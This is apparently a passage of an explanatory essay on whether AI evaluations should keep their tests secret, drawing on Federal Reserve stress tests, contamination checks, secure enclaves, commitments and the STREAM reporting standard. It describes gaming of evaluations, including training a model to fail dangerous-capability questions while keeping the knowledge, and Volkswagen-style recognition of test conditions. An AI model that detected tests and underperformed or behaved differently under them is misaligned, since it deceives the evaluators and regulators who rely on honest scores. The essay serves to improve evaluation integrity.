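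An examiner can also announce what the test covers but hide how much each part counts. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer keeps these weights from a worker. Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between two tasks, and her employer will pay $10 an hour for one of them and nothing for the other. If she knows which one pays, she spends all 10 hours on it. If the employer will decide by tossing a coin, she can spend all 10 hours on one task and get either $100 or nothing, or split her time evenly and be sure of $50. Both choices average $50, so a worker who dislikes risk will split her time, which suits an employer who needs both tasks done, but a worker who doesn't mind risk has no reason to split it.

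### A theory of secret AI tests

Truong and colleagues, who had argued elsewhere for publishing a test's design and keeping its content private, apply this kind of reasoning to AI. In their theory, an evaluator first publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks. A developer decides what kind of model to build, then the evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score. The evaluator wants a model that does well on everything that matters to society, but knows only some of what matters.

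If the evaluator announces a fixed set of tasks, the developer builds a model for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set with gaps can guarantee the best model for society. If the evaluator draws one of its tasks at random, the developer's best plan is to do well on average across every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. For example, an evaluator with no questions in Swahili might still get a model that is good at Swahili, because the developer couldn't rule out a Swahili test.

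This depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues show that society's loss from the developer's choice is at most

$$4B \times d$$

where *B* is the biggest difference any task can show between two models, and *d* is the share of probability that the developer has put on the wrong tasks. The loss can't exceed *B* anyway, so the formula is informative only if *d* is below a quarter. A developer who correctly guesses that the evaluator has only English questions will train for English, however secret the questions are.

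Drawing one task also gives a very noisy score, and the evaluator can reduce the noise by using more tasks. But in this theory the developer sees the tasks after each round, so a more accurate test also reveals more of them. With a pool of 400 tasks, an evaluator who uses 16 per round makes 400 draws in 25 rounds, while one who uses four takes 100 rounds.

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose continually finding and filling gaps in the test, using audits and reports of models failing in use. The faster an evaluator does this, the more it can safely reveal. The researchers simulated 200 rounds with tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, and an evaluator that knew about four of the eight skills involved. The developer strayed furthest from what society needed when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its gaps slowly, a combination the researchers think describes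 many benchmarks today. The simulation included no real developers, though, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that secret tests are harder to audit.

Their theory also leaves out the main danger in the exam example. It assumes the developer always uses all of a fixed training capacity, so a secret test can't make it give up. That is probably realistic for general abilities, because customers pay for those whether or not anyone tests them. It is less realistic for expensive safety work that customers don't notice. A developer who thinks an evaluator probably won't test for some rare hazard may skip the work, while an announced test would at least get the developer to address that hazard.

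### What a bank stress test measures

Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks by estimating how much they would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Since 2020 this test has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the money shareholders have invested in the bank plus the profits it has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose money.

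The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how the Fed calculates the stress capital buffer it adds to a bank's minimum requirement. The calculation starts with the bank's capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The buffer is the fall in that percentage from the start of the test's imagined recession to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends, with a floor of 2.5%. If a bank starts at 12%, falls to 9.5% and plans dividends worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3%. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that is $30 billion. If a bank of that size found a way to look one percentage point safer in the test, it could need up to $10 billion less capital.

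For years the Fed announced the test's recession scenario each February, including paths for unemployment and house prices, and published a general description of its models with the main variables. It didn't publish the full equations with their coefficients, which determine, for instance, how much a rise in unemployment adds to credit-card losses. The Fed has long been willing to publish a model when less depends on it. Anyone can download FRB/US, its model of the American economy, but no bank's capital requirement depends on it.

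Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, studied whether a regulator should reveal its stress-test model to banks. Their theory assumes that a bank can measure its own risks better than the regulator. Revealing the model lets banks take risks that the model misses, but keeping it secret may lead them to avoid sound loans for fear of failing the test. In a 2020 summary with the same title, they cite banks' complaints that a bank could prepare carefully and still face an unexpected and costly failure, as well as evidence that regulatory uncertainty makes banks lend less.

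Publishing a regulator's test model can encourage both sound and dangerous lending. Suppose a set of sound business loans would earn a bank $3 million more than government bonds, and failing the test would cost it $10 million. If the model is secret and the bank thinks the loans give it a 40% chance of failing, the expected cost of $4 million exceeds the gain, so it buys the bonds. If the published model accepts the loans, the bank makes them. But if the model also accepts much more dangerous loans that would earn $5 million more than the bonds, the bank will prefer those, and other people will bear part of the loss if they go bad.

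The regulator could encourage lending without publishing anything by making the test easier. If the chance of failure fell to 20%, the expected cost would be $2 million and the bank would make the sound loans, but more weak banks would also pass. Leitner and Williams find that even when the regulator can adjust the difficulty, some disclosure may still be best, for example if capital shortfalls do little damage or if banks have a strong appetite for risk. The second condition is surprising, since such banks seem the most likely to exploit a published model. Perhaps secrecy has less effect on them because they would take the risks anyway.

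Which effect is larger in practice depends on how wrong the model is and how frightened the banks are, and theory can't settle either.

### The published test that failed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee home loans made by American lenders. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used a stress test to work out how much capital they needed. The tests ran from 2002 to 2008, according to *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds* (Roland, 2015). In September 2008 the government had to take over both companies.

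This test was public. Frame, Gerardi and Willen call it "complex and fully disclosed" in *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013). Their 2015 paper, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examines the part that predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform and finds two main problems. OFHEO never updated the equations or parameters while the rule was in force, and the test assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

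The old parameters and the mild scenario would have produced the same wrong answers if the test had been secret.

Publishing the model might have added to the damage if the companies had used it to find underpriced risks. Suppose the model predicts losses of 1% on each of two kinds of mortgage, and the true figures are 1% and 4%. A company that holds equal amounts of each will lose 2.5%, which is 1.5 percentage points more than predicted. If the company reads the model and puts 90% of its money into the second kind, it will lose 3.7%. The out-of-date model accounts for 1.5 points of the 2.7-point shortfall, and gaming accounts for the other 1.2. An accurate model would have left nothing to exploit, because the company would have needed four times as much capital for the second kind of mortgage as for the first.

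Frame and colleagues don't list gaming as one of the two main problems they identify. Showing that gaming mattered would require evidence that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shifted towards loans whose risk the model underestimated, and did so more than lenders that weren't subject to the test.

Publishing the model could also have helped make it outdated. An American regulator that writes a model into a binding rule normally has to propose any change, invite comments and answer them, which gives it a reason not to update the model. But that delay comes from the duty to consult, so a regulator without that duty could publish just as much and still change its model quickly. The OFHEO case is strong evidence against leaving a test unchanged for years, but only weak evidence against publishing one.

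### The Federal Reserve changes its mind

Large banks had long complained that the Fed's test was opaque and that their requirements fluctuated from year to year. Some people at the Fed agreed. Hintze (2026) mentions Randal Quarles, the Fed's top regulatory official from 2017 to 2021, as an early advocate of more openness.

In December 2024 bank trade associations sued the Fed, arguing that it should put its stress-test models and scenarios out for public comment before using them to set requirements (Barr, 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). Michael Barr, who was then the Fed's top regulatory official and is still a governor, says the Fed announced that it would do so both in anticipation of the lawsuit and in response to it. His successor, Michelle Bowman, supported the change but was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit, according to ABA Banking Journal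 (2025), which is published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Bankers Association.

On 24 October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6 to 1, with Barr against, to propose publishing its full stress test models, as American Banker reported in *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The documents included the equations and coefficients, the limitations of each model, and the alternatives staff had considered.

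The staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), sets out the case for publication. Academics and analysts could suggest improvements, and investors could judge a bank's risks better. A bank could work out how a new line of business would affect its capital requirement, which might encourage it to lend. People would also have more confidence that the test was fair. Christopher Waller, another governor, made the same point in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), and added that the results help set binding requirements, so the Fed should explain how it calculates them.

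The staff admitted two drawbacks. Banks might all come to rely on the Fed's view of risk, which the memo calls a "model monoculture". The Fed might also be slow to change a model while risks built up in an area the model treated leniently.

They tried to limit the delay by requiring consultation only on "material" changes, meaning those that would move any one bank's capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's by at least 0.1. A change that moved the capital of a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets by $1.9 billion could therefore go ahead without consultation, as long as the average bank's ratio moved by less than 0.1 points. Fixing a model that had missed something serious would probably take a bigger change, which would require consultation.

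They also proposed moving the date as of which the Fed assesses each bank's books from 31 December to 30 September. The Fed would then release its draft scenarios in mid-October, too late for a bank to rearrange most of its books to suit the recession in that year's scenarios. The earlier date would not stop a bank from adapting to the Fed's models, which change much less from year to year.

### Barr's objections

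Barr (2025) gives ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. Some concern publication, while others concern the duty to consult or the changes the Fed was making to its models at the same time.

His main worry was that banks could game published models. They could buy assets whose risks the models underestimate, or make their books look safer for a short time. If many banks bought the same assets, a mistake in one model could endanger the whole system. He also pointed out that the Fed was publishing the models to ask whether it should publish them, and that it couldn't take them back if the answer was no.

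In his September speech, Barr gave an example of gaming. In the late 2010s, some banks bought macro hedges, a cheap, short-term form of insurance against a deep recession. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing them at prices that would soon have become prohibitive. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

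This is good evidence that banks will game a stress test if they can, but it is less clearly an argument for secrecy, because the banks did it while the detailed models were secret. They only needed to know that the test would involve a deep recession, which was never in doubt. Publishing the equations should make such tricks easier to find and tune, but it would also let outsiders look for them. Barr complained that the Fed accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate the effect on capital.

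He objected that consultation would be slow and one-sided. Suppose a model has ten assumptions that are too strict and ten that are too lenient, with errors of equal size that cancel out. Banks will complain about the strict ones. If the Fed corrects five of those and leaves the rest, the model becomes too lenient overall, even though every correction was right. Academics could point out the lenient assumptions, but they have much less money at stake.

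Barr also objected that the new models were weaker. He said that in the 2024 or 2025 test, the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point compared with the old models, or roughly $115 billion in all. The Fed expected changes to another model, which projects banks' income before loan losses, to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model would use the banking industry's own estimates. He may well be right, but the Fed could have published its old models unchanged, so this isn't a drawback of publishing.

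Barr and the Fed's staff partly describe the same effect but judge it differently. Banks hold some capital above the requirement in case the next test goes badly. If results become predictable, a bank that used to keep an extra 1% might keep 0.5%. The staff hoped that better planning would free up money for lending, while Barr feared that banks would have less to fall back on in a crisis.

Barr's alternative was to stop using the test to set capital requirements and raise the ordinary requirements to compensate. The Fed could then keep its models secret and change them quickly, because a nonbinding test wouldn't need public comment. He accepted that requirements would then fit each bank's risks less closely.

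### What has happened since

The trade associations welcomed the proposal, saying it would let anyone review the models. The first round of consultation gave Barr's prediction a little support. On 4 February 2026 the Fed finalized the scenarios for that year's test and called them substantially similar to the draft. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* attributes the changes to comments and newer financial data. According to a Federal Reserve memo, they included smaller shocks to certain securities and commodities. One round of modest changes, made partly because of new data, isn't enough to establish a pattern.

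On the same day, the board voted to leave each bank's buffer unchanged until 2027. The Federal Reserve (2026) explained that the delay would let it calculate new buffers with models that took account of public feedback. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*. He had predicted that consultation would make the tests stagnate, and he saw the freeze on "outdated" buffers as proof.

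He had a point, since the Fed ran a test in 2026 and didn't use the result. But the freeze probably didn't lower requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*, reported in June that the banks' total capital fell by less in that year's test than in any since the 2020 reform, so new buffers would probably have been smaller on average than the frozen ones. The total doesn't show whether capital fell by less because the banks were stronger, because the Fed had made the test milder, as Barr said, or because the banks had already learned something useful from the published models.

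The board adopted the final rules on 30 September, again by 6 votes to 1, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report from TNOnline, adds that the Fed will invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two imagined market crashes instead of one, and the Fed will count whichever costs the bank more. That should make it harder to game the test, because a bank that insures itself against one crash may still be exposed to the other.

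From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results. It expects the reforms together to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Averaging alone could do that. If *X* is a bank's result in a given year, the change in its two-year average is

$$\frac{X_t + X_{t-1}}{2} - \frac{X_{t-1} + X_{t-2}}{2} = \frac{X_t - X_{t-2}}{2}$$

Each year, a two-year average changes by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years earlier. If results vary randomly around a steady level, that difference is about as large as the difference between consecutive years, so the average moves about half as much as a single result would. The Fed could have given banks this stability by averaging results while keeping its models secret.

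Barr dissented again, saying the test now lacked credibility. On 3 December the trade groups told the court they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

Nobody knows yet whether banks will game the published models. One way to find out would be to compare the Fed's stress tests with the ones the largest banks have to run on themselves. Where a bank's own model predicts bigger losses on an asset than the Fed's does, the bank knows the Fed is underestimating the risk. If banks start to buy more of those assets than they did before October 2025, Barr was right to worry.

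### Are AI developers like banks?

AI evaluators are in a similar position to other examiners in some ways. An AI developer usually knows more about its model than an outside evaluator, and it gains from a good result. Publishing a test with gaps encourages the developer to train for what the test covers, as the experiments with Chatbot Arena data suggest. AI evaluators also can't take back a publication, and an old test misleads people whether it is public or not.

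The biggest difference between stress tests and AI benchmarks is how they can be gamed. The Fed applies its model, a set of equations, to a bank's real loans and investments. To improve its result, a bank has to change what it owns, which makes the bank safer where the model is accurate. A developer can raise its model's benchmark score by training on the answers, without making the model better at anything else. Publishing test questions is therefore riskier than publishing a stress-test model. The Fed's equations are more like an evaluation's scoring rule, or the reasoning that leads from a score to a judgement about risk.

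Evaluators also have an advantage over the Fed because they can write new questions. The Fed can vary its hypothetical recession, but it must keep modelling the same mortgages and credit cards, and a good model of them can't change much from year to year.

The argument that secrecy deters useful activity applies less to AI. A bank may turn down good borrowers because it can't predict how lending to them will affect its test result. A developer seldom has a similar reason to avoid making its model better at mathematics, since the improvement can only help on a secret mathematics test. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a partial exception. If a high score on a secret biology test led to burdensome restrictions, a developer might limit a model's ability to help with ordinary medical research, to be safe.

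The developer may also want a low score on those tests. It could game them by training a model to refuse or fail the particular questions in the test while leaving the dangerous knowledge in place. Banks have the same incentive to look safer than they are, so stress tests are a closer comparison here than school exams, and Barr's warnings about publication apply more strongly.

The legal argument for openness applies to AI evaluations only where a test has legal consequences. The banks could demand to see the Fed's models because the results determined how much capital they had to hold. A developer has a much weaker claim to see the questions in a voluntary evaluation that only informs the public. If the law made a model's release depend on the same evaluation, the company could fairly ask to know the rule, but it would also have far more to gain from gaming the test. Barr's proposal to separate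 the test from the requirement would avoid this conflict for banks, because ordinary capital rules could set the requirements instead. AI regulators would find the proposal harder to copy because they don't yet have another measure of dangerous capabilities on which to base requirements.

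## How can a result be checked when the test stays secret?

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but readers then have to trust that the evaluator wrote good questions and marked the answers correctly. Evaluators can let outsiders check some of their work in several ways without publishing the whole test.

### Publishing the design but not the questions

Truong and colleagues propose publishing a test's design while keeping its content private. Outsiders could then judge whether the test suits its purpose, and sometimes confirm this with other data. For example, the College Board's studies of SAT scores and university grades include results by demographic group, so readers can check whether the exam predicts grades equally well for each group.

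The other cases they examine are SEAL, Chatbot Arena, HELM and the Face Recognition Vendor Test, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures how well companies' software recognises faces.

| Test | What stays secret | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | Live questions | Specifications and studies of how well scores predict grades |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test | Test data, often even after the test is over | Protocols, error rates and reports on demographic bias |
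| SEAL | Questions, answers and scoring thresholds | Subject areas and a general account of the method |
| Chatbot Arena | Very little | Prompts, answers, votes and the rating formula |
| HELM | Some medical items, to protect patients | Almost everything else |

NIST and Scale AI both hide their test data, but Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST as high and trust in Scale as only moderate. NIST has no commercial stake in the results. Scale sells training data, and publishing a test's design wouldn't remove that conflict of interest.

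Chatbot Arena fits the scheme badly. Truong and colleagues class its content as fairly private because users keep writing new prompts, but they also say the site releases all of them. A developer can still train on the released prompts to prepare for similar new ones.

None of the five tests fully matches the proposal, as its authors acknowledge. The proposal also works better for the SAT than it would for most AI benchmarks, which have nothing like university grades to compare scores with. Publishing a test's design also doesn't let outsiders find faults in its secret questions or answers, as was the case with FrontierMath.

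Some evaluators may want to hide part of the method too. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe how software in Volkswagen's cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. They suggest that Volkswagen couldn't have done this so precisely without knowing the procedure in detail. This is a good reason to vary test conditions and keep the exact ones secret, but an evaluator can still publish what it is trying to measure.

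### The company being tested can see the questions

When a model is tested through its developer's own interface (API), the developer receives the full text of the questions and could keep it. The test can therefore be secret from everyone except the company with the most to gain from seeing it. This is an important difference from school exams, where students forget most of a question's wording.

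Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise not to keep what customers send. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it isn't clear whether the promise covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. Scale AI is stricter and may exclude a model from SEAL if it could have been exposed to the questions through an API.

### Comparing scores on public and hidden questions

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, publishes some of its tasks and divides the rest into two hidden sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through their APIs, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that this carries a small risk of leakage. The fully private set is for its official competition, and only a few partners have it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the leakage risk as the reason OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the semi-private set.

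Outsiders can run the public tasks themselves and compare their result with the score on the hidden tasks, which can reveal contamination. If a model scores 70% on the public set and 60% on the hidden one, it may have been trained on the public tasks. But the hidden tasks might be harder, or the gap might be due to chance.

An evaluator can check whether the hidden set is harder than the public one by giving both to people, as was done with GSM8k and GSM1k. If a model scores ten points lower on the hidden set and people do too, the gap isn't suspicious.

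To judge whether luck could explain the gap, suppose each set has 120 tasks, the number in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{120} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{120}} \approx 0.06$$

or about six percentage points. A gap of ten points is less than two standard errors, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 tasks in each set, the standard error would be about two points and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

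ARC Prize applied the same human check to all three evaluation sets in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), removing any task that fewer than two people had solved. This removes impossible tasks, but it doesn't make the sets equally hard. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten people attempted each task, so a task solved by two people out of ten would pass, as would one solved by two out of two. ARC Prize also tried to even out the distribution of difficulty, which should do more to make the sets equally hard.

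ARC Prize left some of the game mechanics in ARC-AGI-3's hidden set out of the public set, to make it harder for developers to prepare. A model that had never seen any of the tasks could therefore score lower on the hidden set, so a gap between the two scores would be weak evidence of contamination. Giving up this way of detecting contamination for a test that is harder to game is reasonable if readers ignore scores on the public set.

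*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, directly tests the method. Its makers released 30% of the cases and built two systems that cheated. One, based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, could consult the released cases and expert answers. The other was a smaller model trained on the released material. Both scored almost perfectly on the released cases and clearly worse on the hidden ones. Comparing the two scores can therefore catch blatant cheating, but the gap would be smaller if a developer trained on only a few of the cases.

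*GIM* (2026) reports no sign of contamination on another benchmark, based on public and private results for 47 model configurations. The correlation between the two sets of results was about 0.97, and the differences were small, with a median well below the usual margin of error for one model. The small differences matter because the correlation would also be high if every model had gained ten points on the public items.

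Outsiders still have to trust the hidden score itself. Finding no gap between scores on the two sets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained on both would score equally well on each.

### Retiring questions and writing new ones

An evaluator can write new questions for each round and publish the old ones when it stops using them. A model can't have trained on questions that nobody had written yet, and outsiders can check the old ones once they are published.

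Truong and colleagues show why new questions matter by citing an informal test from 2023, in which Horace He gave GPT-4 some of the easiest problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If all 20 had been equally hard for it, the chance of its ten successes all being on older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, although the recent problems could have been somewhat harder.

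Published old questions also help outsiders judge the ones still in use. Suppose an evaluator has 400 questions and publishes 100 of them, chosen at random. If outsiders find that 12 of the 100 have wrong answers, they can estimate that about 5% to 19% of the remaining 300 do too. This works only if the choice is random, since an evaluator could otherwise publish the questions it had checked most carefully.

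Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable unless the questions are equally hard. To check this, an evaluator can give the new questions to an old model. If it scored 60% in the first round and gets 50% in the second, the new questions are probably about ten points harder, and the evaluator can adjust for the difference. This requires the old model to be still available and unchanged, which isn't always true of commercial models.

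New questions also cost money. At the $200 to $2,000 that Barber and Denain reported for a typical training task, 100 new tasks would cost $20,000 to $200,000 per round. An evaluator can save money by writing a large stock at the start and using it gradually. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, has a reserve of prompts that no model has ever processed.

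Publishing old questions isn't suitable for a test about weapons, because the questions would remain dangerous after the evaluator stopped using them.

### Blind testing by a neutral body

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers haven't seen. According to NIST (2026), researchers can contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to find out how leading models do on it, and developers can submit a model to see how it compares with others on the same data.

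The first three tests have models interpret images. They cover quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons) in 641 trials, human genetic variants in 10,000 and public emergencies in 3,000. NIST's *AITE Overview* links to a public test plan for each, so outsiders can examine the design, as Truong and colleagues recommend. NIST also promises to post the results for every system submitted and the name of the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to test 27 versions and reveal only the best, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena.

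Outsiders have to trust NIST to guard the data and mark the answers correctly. NIST says in its *FAQs* that it will protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material. Any model that works with AITE's interface can take part, but the *FAQs* don't specify whether a closed model would run on NIST's computers or its developer's. If it ran on the developer's computers, the developer could see the questions.

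It is too early to judge the programme. NIST launched it with results from a single model, and warns that scores on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to other work. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away.

### Testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets

Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a *mutual privacy problem*. Let *P* be what each side wants to keep private and *R* what each side needs to know about the other, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem arises when

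$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

The evaluator and the model's owner each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need to see the model's internal workings, which the owner regards as a trade secret. The owner may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within agreed limits, but this could reveal the test questions.

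One solution is an intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and the developer would have to give up some control. Another solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operators can't read it.

To use an enclave, the two sides first request a fingerprint of the software it is running. The chip signs this fingerprint with a secret key, and each side checks that it matches the software they agreed on. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions. Once both sides have approved the test code, the enclave runs it, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

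The code for running the model or marking the answers may itself be secret, which makes it hard for the other side to approve. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved operations, such as ordinary arithmetic, that can't send data out of the enclave.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial, in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute in 2024. In place of a secret model and secret test data, they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the data and running the test took only about one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a company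 with a secret model might not accept.

In 2026 Google DeepMind took part in a trial with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with prompts from MLCommons' reserve, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. When Google announced the trial in August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) stated that Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

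Trask, Messing and colleagues are more cautious in their technical report. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering work, so some of it still ran, and no one outside Google could inspect it or restrict it to approved operations. The project told AVERI, which accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system from its source code to confirm the fingerprint, and the project relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the report that identified the software.

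An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against the user. In this trial Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test, so the evaluators had to trust it more than the term "double-blind" suggests. The arrangement was still considerably better than an ordinary API, because Google would probably have had to subvert its own security on purpose to read the prompts, whereas an API's routine logs could capture them by accident.

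The report gives no scores, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how well the model performed. The test used a small model on one graphics chip, and the largest models would need many connected enclaves. The participants wrote the report themselves. They reported a computing slowdown of less than 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer could submit one version of a model for testing and release another. Even a perfect enclave wouldn't reveal the switch. They think cryptography might eventually prove that the two versions match, and in the meantime suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works.

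### Publishing a fingerprint now and the test later

The fingerprints in these trials come from a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. An evaluator can therefore publish the fingerprint of a secret test today and the test itself in two years. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint to confirm that the evaluator hasn't altered the test. This method is called a cryptographic commitment.

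The same method works for forecasts. An AI company might not want to publish a forecast that reveals its plans, but it could publish the fingerprint and release the forecast later. A short forecast needs an extra precaution. If the file contains only a year, a reader can compute the fingerprint of every year from 2026 to 2100 and see which one matches. The forecaster prevents this by adding a long random string *r* to the message *m* before applying the hash function *H*, and publishing

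$$c = H(r, m)$$

She reveals *r* and *m* together later.

A commitment proves only that the file existed when someone published its fingerprint and hasn't changed since. A forecaster could commit to ten different years in ten places and reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so readers need to know about all her commitments. An evaluator could commit to one test and run another. Outsiders might catch this by giving the revealed questions to the same model, if it is still available.

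A commitment also doesn't show that a test is any good. If Epoch had published a fingerprint of FrontierMath in 2025, the fingerprint would have proved that the faulty problems were the original ones.

Commitments become more useful if the evaluator also publishes a random sample of the questions. Epoch could have published a separate fingerprint for each of FrontierMath's 350 problems and let a public lottery choose 35 to reveal. Epoch then couldn't have picked the best problems or secretly corrected the chosen ones before revealing them. Since 147 of the 350 problems were faulty, the sample would have contained about 15 faulty ones on average, and mathematicians could have started looking for them while the other 315 problems stayed secret.

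## What is disclosed today, and what must be?

Few evaluators use enclaves or cryptographic commitments yet. Anyone who wants to judge an AI company's safety tests mostly has to rely on its model report, and the company decides most of what goes into it. California and the European Union now require some disclosure but leave much of the detail to the companies.

### A checklist for model reports

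Researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, together with an independent researcher, proposed a reporting standard called STREAM. The first version, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It lists 28 criteria in six groups, which the researchers refined with comments from 23 experts, some of them at leading AI companies.

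| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What the test measures, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and what a question looks like |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, the origin of the marking criteria, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompting and tools |
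| Performance | 3 | Scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results |

For each criterion, a developer earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirement and one point for meeting the full requirement. For a human baseline, the developer must at least report the number of people and their qualifications, and to earn the full point it must also explain how it recruited them.

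One of STREAM's invented examples shows why a report should explain in advance which scores matter. A developer decides that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has them, because multiple-choice questions are easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. Without this explanation, a reader who saw a score of 65% might think the model was dangerous, or that it was barely better than a student and therefore safe.

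A developer gets credit only for what is in the model report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores, the developer has to copy them into the report. This adds only a sentence or two, and readers don't have to find and read the paper.

STREAM also lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body provides a statement about them. Readers then have to trust the independent body, but they no longer rely only on the company that wants to sell the model.

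McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for a poor test by describing it well enough for readers to see that it was poor. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully meets every criterion, which seems too strict. Readers can still learn much more from a report that omits how many days the safety team had to think than from one that omits the human baseline.

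### What three reports left out

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully met eight for at least one test. Another eight were met only in part, and no report met the other seven.

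This count combines the best parts of all three reports, so each report scored lower on its own. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one laboratory-protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what readers would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, and it did somewhat better than they did. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons isn't quite fair, because the experts took a harder version of SecureBio's virology test than Gemini did.

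OpenAI's results on the same virology test didn't show that o3 had improved on the older o1. OpenAI used the easier version, in which each question has one right answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models the version it recommends, in which they have to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything. But readers had no reason to suspect that 59% might be close to the highest score the easier version could produce.

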